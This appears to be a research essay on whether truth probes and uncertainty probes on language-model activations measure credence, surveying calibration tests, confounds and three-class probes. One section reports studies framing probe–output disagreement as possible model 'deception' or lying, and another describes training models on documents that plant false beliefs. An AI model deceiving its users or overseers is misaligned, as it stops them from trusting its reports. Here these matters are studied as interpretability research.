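A statement's projection is its position along a truth direction. If the probe's intercept is zero, the Agadir statement, which scores 0.80, has a projection of 1.39. A statement about Lima with twice that projection, 2.78, would score 0.94. The model may not be more confident about the Lima statement, and even if it is, the two projections may not show by how much.

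### Order, interval and probability

On the weakest reading, the projections show that the model is more confident about Lima than about Agadir, but not how much more. To support this reading, researchers need pairs of claims where they know from other evidence which one the model is more confident about, such as which one it would rather bet on. The projections should rank each pair the same way.

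On a stronger reading, the projection is an interval scale, on which equal distances represent equal differences in the log-odds of the model's credence. Urns would make a good test. Suppose the odds of drawing a red ball from four urns are 1, 3, 9 and 27 to 1. The chances are then 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%, and the log-odds rise by 1.1 from each urn to the next. If the model adopts these chances as its credences, the projections of the statement "The next ball will be red" should be evenly spaced across the four urns.

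On the strongest reading, a single conversion from projection to probability also works for every topic. Researchers would fit the conversion on the urns and then apply it unchanged to statements about rivers and medicines, where it should predict the odds at which the model will act. The graded-scale test requires this reading because a score of 0.8 has to mean the same degree of confidence for every statement.

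The logistic function doesn't settle the matter, because its log-odds concern the truth of statements in the researcher's collection, not the model's confidence.

### What else can move a projection

Nothing in the usual training procedure rewards a probe for placing the model's most confident beliefs furthest out. Every true statement has the same label, whether the model is nearly certain of it or barely leans towards it. The support vector machine in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* is an extreme case. With y = 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the standard loss for this kind of probe is:

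loss = max(0, 1 − yz)

Under a hinge loss, a true statement has zero loss at both z = 1.2 and z = 5, so training does not favor either value. In logistic regression, the loss keeps falling as z increases, but it follows the same rule for all true statements, regardless of the model's confidence. Projections could still track confidence if the model's activations shift steadily in one direction as its confidence grows, because the line from the average false statement to the average true one would then tend to point the same way. Researchers have to check whether the activations shift like this.

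The size of the activation also matters. With θ as the angle between the weights and the activation:

w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

Doubling the activation h doubles w·h without changing the direction of h. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether a magnitude computed from the truth direction and a second direction measures commitment to a claim in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. From earlier to later layers, this magnitude grew from 2.83 to 5.91 for true statements and from 2.65 to 5.86 for false ones. It roughly doubled for both, so a large value did not indicate that the model accepted the claim.

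A probe can also respond to familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses statements that are neither true nor false to separate familiarity from truth. Some concern well-known fiction, which a model has probably read about, and others concern entities that the researchers made up. If the statements about well-known fiction have higher projections, a difference in truth can't explain it.

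A statement's typicality can also affect its projection. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on generated documents that presented false claims as fact, then fitted a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, including those claims. The probe relied partly on features for "normalness", such as being statistically ordinary or culturally conservative, and it counted features for hypothetical scenarios against a statement. Such a probe could give a strange but true statement a lower projection than an ordinary false one, even if the model is certain about both.

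If false statements in the training set tend to be longer, adding words that don't affect a statement's truth can lower its projection. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that chat formatting also shifts probe scores up or down, so it compares groups of statements instead of interpreting raw scores. If the shift is the same for every statement, their ranking stays the same, but no single conversion from score to probability can be right in both formats.

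### Statements of intermediate probability

Most training sets contain only clear truths and clear falsehoods, so the informative cases are statements that fall between the two. These statements should have intermediate projections if a projection measures confidence, but should split into two clusters, some with the truths and some with the falsehoods, if it marks an all-or-nothing belief.

The most detailed evidence concerns how plausible an event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used sentences about four kinds of events, such as chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of kinds, they averaged the differences between the activations of matching sentences to get a direction much like a mass-mean probe's. They then projected sentences onto three of these directions and used the projections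 in a regression to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table compares some results for Gemma-2-9B with those of a regression that used only the probability the model assigns to the sentence's words.

| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from projections | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
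| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The sentence about staying awake for five days falls between clusters, and it also divides people almost evenly. More generally, the sentences between clusters were the ones people disagreed about. Projections onto the probable–improbable direction also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event is.

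These results support the order reading, at least for plausibility. The sentences' wording might explain part of the order, because *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that the words' average surprisal in models also rises at each step from probable to inconceivable. But wording can't explain all of it, because in models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, even when the test sentences included pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

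The evidence for the stronger readings is weaker. Lepori and colleagues needed all three directions to reproduce people's finest distinctions, and the one from impossible to inconceivable mainly tracked how easy a sentence is to imagine, so a step along it isn't the same kind of change as a step from probable to improbable. The 67% for staying awake for five days is also a prediction about people, because the regression was fitted to people's answers. The model could be certain that this is possible, since people have stayed awake for longer.

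Truth probes also give intermediate scores to falsehoods that people once believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* rescaled its probes so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to play historical figures, falsehoods that the figures would have believed averaged 0.43, while truths they would have accepted averaged 0.86. This training had raised the falsehoods' average by only 0.05, so it was well above 0 beforehand.

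One of these falsehoods is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A model trained on a lot of physics is presumably almost certain that this is false, so a score near 0.4 is unlikely to be its credence. The score may instead reflect how plausible the claim sounds. According to the paper, its probes might track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. The average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. It would be 0.43 if every falsehood scored 0.43, or if 43% scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

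The same ambiguity affects Slocum and colleagues' results on false claims at four levels of plausibility, from Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS to gravity following an inverse cube law. After the model was trained on the generated documents, an ordinary truth probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Because this measure counts classifications, its drop for the least plausible claims could come from a gradual change in the projections or from more projections landing in the "false" cluster.

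Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a probe trained on two labels will classify contested claims, and claims about places the model has never encountered, as true or false instead of marking them as undecided. A linear probe can return 0.5, but it isn't trained to do so when the model has no belief either way. A confident score for a claim about an unfamiliar place may therefore reflect how the probe was trained more than what the model believes.

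True and false statements can overlap along a truth direction even when the facts are clear. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found such overlap in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an AUROC of 0.795 on one dataset. This overlap could reflect degrees of confidence, but noise around an all-or-nothing belief would produce it too.

When an event's probability is known, researchers can compare it with the projection. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models records of coin tosses and subtracted the average activation for records with 25% heads from the average for records with 75% heads. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations could change its prediction. If the direction also works as a scale, a record with 50% heads should fall halfway between the two averages along it.

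However, the chance in the prompt may not be the model's credence. Li and colleagues measured how closely a model's prediction follows the proportion of heads, using a slope that equals 1 when it follows perfectly. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, the slope was 0.74 if the prompt contained a record of 64 tosses but only 0.01 if it contained someone else's estimate of the chance. When the smaller models instead estimated the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, they followed reported chances much more closely than records. A researcher comparing projections with known chances therefore has to decide which of the model's predictions the projection should match.

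Real-world forecasts have intermediate probabilities too, but Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's forecast was right, so the probes' scores don't show where the forecast event would lie on a truth direction.

### Statistical decision confidence

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) use a test that doesn't require knowing the model's credence in any particular claim. The test comes from neuroscience, where researchers study confidence in animals that can't report it. Kumaran and colleagues apply it to the answer-logit difference (LD), the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. LD measures the model's output, so their results are not evidence about truth probes.

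The test assumes an observer who receives noisy evidence:

d = Δ + ε

Δ is the strength of the evidence for answer A, negative if it favours B, and ε is noise. The observer chooses A if d is positive and B if it is negative. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that this choice is correct given d, and it increases with the size of d. If LD rises and falls with d, it should have four signatures:

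1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A gets stronger.
2. LD rises with the evidence for A, from negative values to positive ones.
3. Among equally difficult items, answers with a larger |LD| are more often right.
4. As items get easier, |LD| rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones. Plotted against ease, the two lines form a pattern called the folded X.

The fall for wrong answers is the surprising part. Here is what the formula predicts if the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

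| Evidence Δ | Share of right answers | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, only unusually large noise can cause a mistake, and d usually ends up just past zero. A signal that measured only how easy an item looks might predict correctness very well, but it would rise as items got easier even for wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues therefore treat the folded X as more diagnostic than accuracy or calibration.

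The same input always produces the same LD, so the experiments needed another source of noise. They varied irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape, while holding the strength of the evidence constant. In the three visual tasks, a model judged which of two noise patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. In a memory task, a model judged which of two cities had more people, and the ratio of their populations served as the strength of the evidence.

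The table shows some of the main results. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of a right answer increase for each extra unit of |LD| among items of similar difficulty. The slopes show how |LD| changes as the evidence gets stronger. Their units differ between rows, so only their signs can be compared.

| Model and task | Odds ratio | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
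| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contrast | 61 | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, circle size | 4.32 | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | 1.73 | +48.7 | about flat |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | 2.02 | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | 1.41 | +13.8 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cities | 1.36 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B, cities | 1.13 | +0.68 | −0.59 |

The folded X appeared in every result from these simple tasks except Gemma 3's on contrast. The city results are the most relevant to factual claims. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time there, and the population ratio only weakly predicted its individual answers, but the folded X still appeared.

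The full pattern disappeared in more complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects, and the researchers varied how blurred the images were. For right answers, |LD| rose as the images became sharper. For wrong answers, it was roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task and rose slightly in the other. A larger |LD| still predicted right answers better than blur alone, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072.

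Kumaran and colleagues don't conclude that LD stopped measuring confidence. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so they can't say what an ideal observer's confidence would look like. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, suggest a more specific explanation. In their simulations, if an observer can tell how difficult each item is, ideal confidence rises with clarity for both right and wrong answers. A driver in heavy rain, for example, may be unsure whether a traffic light is red partly because she can see how bad the view is. A model may well detect that an image is blurred, so the missing pattern is weak evidence against reading LD as confidence.

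Finding the pattern isn't conclusive either. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* compared seven ways of computing confidence, and all of them gave lower confidence to mistakes on easier items. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* adds that the pattern can appear whether or not confidence uses the same internal evidence as the decision. People don't always show the pattern either. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, their confidence in wrong answers rose on the easiest questions, and GPT-4's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less clearly than people's did.

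Any signal that always increases with d would pass all four tests, so the tests support only the order reading. In a follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues told Qwen to withhold an answer about contrast unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with a small |LD|, but 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. Its decisions closely followed the order of |LD|, but its cut-off was far from 60% accuracy.

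### Running the test on a truth probe

The city task is the easiest to adapt because it needs no images. A researcher could take a truth probe trained on other statements and apply it to "Lagos has more people than Lima" and "Lima has more people than Lagos". The difference between the two projections, D, would replace LD. Subtracting removes anything that affects both statements equally, such as their length or the chat format. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions break down when a judgement depends on computing and storing intermediate results, so the researcher should first check that the probe gets very easy comparisons right.

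She would then ask the model which city is larger and score its answer as right or wrong. Using the sign of D as the answer would be a mistake. The probe's own noise could then produce a folded X even if the model were completely certain every time, because a noisy measurement of almost anything that tracks population behaves like d in the formula.

With D measured towards the city the model chose, the model's mistakes become informative:

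| What the probe tracks | D on the model's mistakes as comparisons get easier |
|---|---|
| The evidence behind the model's answer | Positive, but shrinks towards zero |
| Which city really is larger | Negative, and moves further from zero |
| The model's answer, plus how easy the comparison looks | Positive, and grows |

She would also check whether a larger D towards the chosen city predicts right answers among comparisons with similar population ratios.

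To test the probability reading, she would have to vary the reliability of the model's information independently of the population ratio, perhaps by comparing famous cities with obscure ones. If D measures the model's credence, and its credences are about equally well calibrated for both groups, a value of D that goes with 80% accuracy for famous cities should also go with 80% for obscure ones. If D measures only the raw strength of the evidence, the same value should go with lower accuracy for the obscure cities.

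## Signals of uncertainty that are not signals of truth

A truth probe could score each of these statements at 0.5: "This fair coin will land heads", "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "A man who is 178 centimetres tall is tall". Staakess and Marbate are invented names. A careful person might neither accept nor reject any of the three, but a credence of one half clearly fits only the first.

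### Three ways to be undecided

Someone who knows a coin is fair has a definite credence of 0.5 in heads. She should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and the same for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. Hearing that the last toss came up tails gives her no reason to change either price.

Someone who has never heard of Staakess has no opinion about where it is. If we give her a credence of 0.5 that it is in Marbate, we should do the same for Soldovadago and any third country she has never heard of. Her credences would add up to at least 1.5, but they should add up to at most 1, because a city normally lies in only one country. Some philosophers represent her state by a range of credences, such as 0.1 to 0.9, and others say that she has no credence at all. She might refuse to bet either way at 40 cents, and one look at a reliable atlas could settle the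 question.

A person can know a man's exact height, and know how everyone uses the word "tall", and still be unwilling to say whether he is tall. On one view, the claim that he is tall has no definite truth value. On a rival view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall but nobody can know what it is, which would make vagueness a kind of ignorance. Lepori and colleagues' sentence about staying awake for five days may partly be vague, since people who agree on the facts can disagree about what counts as possible.

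A linear truth probe returns 0.5 whenever w·h + b = 0, which leaves 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations free. The activations for the three statements could be far apart in those dimensions and still get the same score. Recalibration can't separate them either. To tell the three states apart, a researcher needs at least one more measurement.

### A probe with a third answer

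Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They object to the usual assumption that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one axis, which means support for a statement always equals 1 minus support for its negation. They also object to treating labels about the world as labels for what the model has learned. For example, Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model may have learned nothing about Bissau. They also doubt that the last token always carries the signal.

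Their probe, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning, a method for data with labels on groups of items but not on individual items. Here, a group is the set of token activations from one statement. To train the part of the probe that detects truth, they assume that a true statement has at least one token with a truth signal and that other statements have none. In "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco.", the correct value might be +1 for the token "Morocco" and −1 for each of the other eight tokens, for an average of −7/9, or about −0.78.

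Training has three stages:

1. A support vector machine looks for a direction along which the tokens of each true statement average at least this much, while every token of the other statements scores −1 or less.
2. The highest-scoring tokens in true statements get a positive label, provided they come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Morocco". All other tokens get a negative label.
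3. An ordinary support vector machine learns from these token labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither" in this way, then fit a function that turns the three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

Conformal prediction then decides which labels to keep. It gives each candidate label y a score for how badly it fits:

misfit(y) = [1 − (p_y − largest probability among the other labels)] / 2

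Suppose the probabilities for a statement are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The method compares each of these with the misfits of the correct labels in a separate set of statements, and keeps a label unless its misfit is among roughly the largest 10%. If it keeps only "true", the probe returns "true". If it keeps several labels, or none, the probe abstains. On new statements of the same kind, the kept labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average.

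Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" class, they wrote statements using names that a program generated from the letter patterns of real ones, after checking that the new names weren't already in use. One of these statements was "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a scale where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is chance. The true–false probe can label a statement "neither" only by abstaining, while the sAwMIL figures come from a version that must classify every statement.

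| Method | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| True–false probe that can abstain | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| sAwMIL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The true–false probe often placed invented places well inside the regions for confident "true" or "false" answers. It should have abstained on them if they simply fell in the middle of a truth axis. A three-class support vector machine that read only the last token transferred to new subjects much better than the true–false probe, with average scores of 0.61 to 0.77 against 0.21 to 0.43. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the third class, though sAwMIL did better still.

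### What the third class measures

These results show that activations contain a signal that separates invented names from real ones, but it is less clear whether the signal marks the absence of an opinion. The probe may be detecting unfamiliar names, which would also explain why it transfers from invented cities to invented medicines. Real but obscure towns would be a harder test, because a model may recognise a town's name without knowing its country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest checking the result on more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

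The label "neither" is also debatable. A well-read person who has never heard of Staakess or Marbate might conclude that they don't exist and reject the claim. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly, it called 65% of the claims about invented cities false and only 27% neither.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that their directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, and they concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood on a single axis. But their method could produce this result even if models did use a single axis. Suppose one dimension of the activation encodes truth and another encodes familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, 0). The best direction for separating true statements from the rest is (1, 1), and the best direction for separating false ones is (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular,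 even though truth and falsehood are opposites in the first dimension.

Their definition of "neither" doesn't separate the coin from Staakess. They count a statement as neither if the model's knowledge doesn't give enough support to either the statement or its negation. If the threshold is 0.9, the coin claim qualifies because it and its negation each have support of 0.5, and the Staakess claim qualifies because it and its negation have almost none. The probe could still separate them in principle, by splitting the coin's probability between "true" and "false" and assigning nearly all of Staakess's to "neither". Their data include no coins or vague claims, so we don't know whether it would.

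Conformal prediction also doesn't solve the labeling problem they identify, because its guarantee concerns the researcher's labels, not the model's beliefs. They tested whether models use the direction for "true" by pushing activations along it. This changed the probability of the correct next words more than that of random ones, and by a wider margin than the simplest true–false direction did. They didn't run this test on the direction for "neither", so we can't yet say whether a model uses that signal when generating text. Researchers have since used sAwMIL to measure conditional belief.

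### An earlier attempt without labels

The idea of an uncertain class is older than sAwMIL. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a truth probe without labels, using pairs of contradictory statements. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for a statement and its negation, the loss for the pair is:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give a loss of 0.25, while scores of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The method therefore encourages extreme scores even for the outcome of a fair coin toss.

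*Does It Know?* extends the method with a third class for uncertain statements, still without labels. Excluding these statements made the remaining true-or-false classifications more accurate across several models and tasks. Its test data contain true and altered facts from news articles, each with a date, so researchers can select events from after a model's training. These events can involve familiar people and places, so a probe can rely less on unusual names to detect what the model doesn't know. But a model may still have a credence about an event it hasn't read about. For example, it could be fairly confident that a popular president won re-election, and a probe that marks every later event as unknown would miss this.

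### Does the model know the answer?

Other probes start from a question and estimate something about the model's own answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. The probe's target for each question was the share of right answers over 32 runs, so a question the model got right 15 times had a target of 0.47. The probe read the last layer's activation at the end of the question.

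They then asked whether the same parts of the model produce the answer and the probe's score, using a method called causal tracing. For a question such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?", they first ran the model normally. Next, they erased the input vectors for "Google Street View", which usually lowered both the probability of the right answer, m, and the probe's score, p. Finally, they restored the original activations at one location at a time. If both numbers depend on the same parts of the model, they should recover together:

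(m_restored − m_erased) / (m_normal − m_erased) = (p_restored − p_erased) / (p_normal − p_erased)

Suppose erasing the name lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.4. If restoring an activation raises p to 0.6, halfway back to its original value, the formula predicts that m will also recover halfway, to 0.5. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most of the cases tested across eight models. In experiments that switched off whole components instead, a similar prediction explained a median of 33%.

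Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty comes mainly from the process that produces its answer. Their results fit this, but a probe that measured only how well known the subject is would also fail when the subject's name disappeared and recover when it returned. They also left out questions where the right answer had a probability of 5% or less. This excludes confident mistakes, which best separate confidence from correctness. From the cases they examined, they suggest that the probe may sometimes follow the path that leads to the wrong answer, as a measure of the model's confidence should.

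Other probes estimate semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a version in which answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. With p_k as the share of answers in group k:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

In the invented example, the shares for Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the entropy is 0.80. If every answer named the same country, the entropy would be 0. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a probe to predict whether the entropy is above a threshold, and finds that the probe can do this from the question alone, before the model writes anything. A score of 0.8 from such a probe means that the answers will probably vary a lot, but it isn't a credence in any of them.

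### Predicting success before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a correctness direction learned from trivia questions also worked on other factual subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on questions about cities and 0.77 on Olympic medals. A classifier that used another company's embeddings of the questions instead of Llama's activations reached only 0.67 on cities and 0.57 on medals. On school mathematics problems, the trivia direction was no better than chance.

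Some models replied "I don't know" to questions even though the prompt asked for an answer. These questions scored lower on the direction than those the models answered incorrectly, and the researchers take this as a sign that the direction captures confidence. But they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, which weakens the evidence. If a model's activation already shows that it is about to decline, the direction could have learned to detect this. Familiarity may also contribute to the scores. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of its highest-scoring mistakes put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late.

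In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, and most of these probes had an AUROC above 0.7. So activations can contain information about success in mathematics even though a direction learned from trivia questions doesn't detect it. They also compared how well probes ranked competition problems by difficulty ratings based on students' results and by the model's own success rate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B can reason at three levels of effort before answering. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

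| Reasoning effort | Correlation with difficulty for students | Correlation with the model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The model's activations clearly encode what people find hard, so a probe meant to measure the model's uncertainty could easily measure that instead. But the two signals differ, because the success probes predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did.

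On other mathematics problems, raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear success probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, but it was much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates on the competition problems. Some of the decline in the table may be noise, since Lugoloobi and colleagues ran this model only five times per problem. But we should also expect some decline if the model becomes confident by working through a problem, because a probe applied to the activation before the reasoning starts can at best measure the model's confidence at that moment.

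### From confidence in an answer to credence in a claim

Suppose someone asks a model for the chance that a fair coin will land heads, and it answers "one half" every time. Its confidence in this answer should be close to 1, and the semantic entropy of its answers is 0, but its credence in heads is 0.5.

The two kinds of confidence are related. Let c(a) be the model's credence that answer a is right, and q(a) the probability that it will give that answer. If the model can predict its own answers, its confidence that it will be right should be:

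s = Σ_a q(a) c(a)

If a model has credences of 0.40 in Morocco, 0.35 in Algeria and 0.25 in Tunisia, and always answers "Morocco", its confidence should be 0.40. We can therefore derive confidence from credences if we also know how the model chooses its answers. Deriving credences from confidence is harder. If the model always answers "Morocco" with a confidence of 0.40, we know its credence in Morocco, but not how it divides the remaining 0.60. If we don't know what it will answer, we can't assign the 0.40 to any country.

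For a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, a model's confidence in its answer fully determines its credence in the claim. If that confidence is s, its credence is s after a "yes" and 1 − s after a "no". This works only if s is the model's own confidence, which a correctness probe's score may not match. If a model is certain that Agadir is in Algeria, it will answer "no" when asked whether Agadir is in Morocco, and an ideal correctness probe will score that answer 0 because it is wrong. Using that score as s would give the model a credence of 1 that Agadir is in Morocco, the opposite of what it believes.

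### Are uncertainty signals better candidates for credence?

There is a good case for preferring uncertainty signals. Researchers can train a probe for semantic entropy without knowing any right answers, so the labels don't train it to follow the truth when the model is confidently mistaken. An uncertainty signal could also help show whether a truth score of 0.5 means that the model is unsure or that the truth probe is weak.

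A credence is always in a particular claim, but an uncertainty signal doesn't specify which one. If a model's credence in a claim is c, its confidence in its best yes-or-no answer is the larger of c and 1 − c, which is 0.8 whether c is 0.8 or 0.2. Negating the claim should change a credence of 0.8 to 0.2 but leave this confidence unchanged. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, because it is 0.80 whether Morocco or Algeria gets 70% of the answers. P(IK) and success probes also give wrong readings when the model is confidently mistaken. A signal that predicts correctness may not match the confidence a model expresses, since the directions for the two can be almost perpendicular.

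A researcher could use a truth probe to tell which side the model favours and an uncertainty probe to tell how strongly it favours that side. For yes-or-no claims, using both gives a better estimate of the model's credence than using either alone, provided that the truth probe follows the model's judgement and the uncertainty probe measures its confidence. The combined number would describe a state of the model only if the model also combines the two signals when it acts.

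A variation on the coin and Staakess examples could test what an uncertainty signal measures. Researchers could offer a model both 40-cent tickets on the coin, then both tickets on whether a real but obscure town is in a particular country. If the model buys both tickets on the coin but neither on the town, they could look for a signal that differs between the two cases and add it to the activations for the coin. If the model then refuses both coin tickets but still gives the chance of heads as one half, the signal probably affects the model's willingness to act on a number without changing the number.

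## Probe scores compared with token probabilities and stated confidence

The imaginary model's four readouts for Agadir were 0.80 from the probe, 0.62 from token probabilities, 0.95 from stated confidence and 0.70 from sample agreement. Even if all four had been near 0.80, that would not have shown that they measure the same internal state, because measures can also agree when they respond to the same outside fact.

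### What agreement would show

Probe scores, token probabilities and stated confidence may rise and fall together because they all depend on the difficulty of the question, even if none of them measures the model's degree of belief. An obscure question may lower the probe score and the token probability, make the stated confidence more cautious, and make the sampled answers vary more. Similarly, if two of Jackson's friends know that she tends to skip the gym when it rains, their estimates of whether she will go rise and fall together because both check the forecast, but neither estimate measures her own confidence that she will go.

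One check is the partial correlation, which is what remains of the correlation between measures x and y after removing what the easiness of the questions, e, predicts about each:

r_xy·e = (r_xy − r_xe r_ye) / √[(1 − r_xe²)(1 − r_ye²)]

If a probe's scores and stated confidence each have a correlation of 0.8 with easiness and 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for easiness is zero. If their correlation with each other is 0.80 instead, the partial correlation is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44, so something besides easiness connects them.

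*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe trained to predict the model's errors may just learn to recognise history questions, and would then wrongly predict that the model can't answer one about Lincoln.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations from early in a model's reasoning did little to improve predictions of success across questions when those predictions already accounted for difficulty. The activations could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

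Lu found that a probe trained on correctness tended to follow the model's judgement, measured by the token probability of "Yes", when that judgement conflicted with the facts. This is the best evidence that a probe and an output-based measure agree for reasons beyond question difficulty. Each training question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so the probe could not have learned its direction from difficulty. Shared sensitivity to truth can't explain the agreement either, because the correct ranking in these cases was the opposite one.

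### What disagreement would show

Scores of 0.80 and 0.62 could measure the same state on different scales. But if the Agadir statement has the higher probe score and the Lima statement has the higher token probability, no change of scale can reconcile the two measures. At least one of them must then reflect something besides the model's credence, even if that is only noise.

By 2023, several researchers had found that probes were more accurate than models' own outputs, and some had compared the models to liars. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this comparison using two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their illustration, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. They sorted such disagreements by how confident each side was:

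| Type | Model's output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confidently wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confidently wrong | Confidently right |
| Heterogeneity | Unsure, or confidently right | Confidently right where the output is unsure, and unsure where it is right |

They kept the word "deception" from earlier work without claiming that the models intended anything. Cases given this label were rare on two of their three datasets. They were more common on the third, a set of true and false assertions, but cases where the probe was wrong were also more common there. Most disagreements occurred when the probe, the model's output, or both were uncertain, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration.

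As in the calibration comparisons, only the probes had learned from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs scored 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points higher than the probe on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

A weighted average of probe and output was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute most disagreements between probe and output to different pathways for predicting the answer. The gain from averaging only weakly supports this explanation, because averaging two noisy readings of a single state also tends to improve accuracy.

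### A correct ranking behind a misplaced threshold

Later work revived the idea that models encode more knowledge than their outputs show. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three models on four kinds of fact. In all 12 combinations, a probe separated right from wrong candidate answers better than every output-based measure tested, including P(True). The average advantage was 57% for a Gemma model but only 14% for a Llama model.

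In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked how much of this kind of knowledge is missing from the output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time.

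They then looked at the margin, the raw score for "YES" minus the raw score for "NO". Applying the logistic function to the margin gives the usual token probability, so any positive margin means a probability above 0.5 for "YES". All 1,200 margins were positive, but valid conclusions tended to have larger ones. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin close to zero and largely kept the margins in the same order.

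| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
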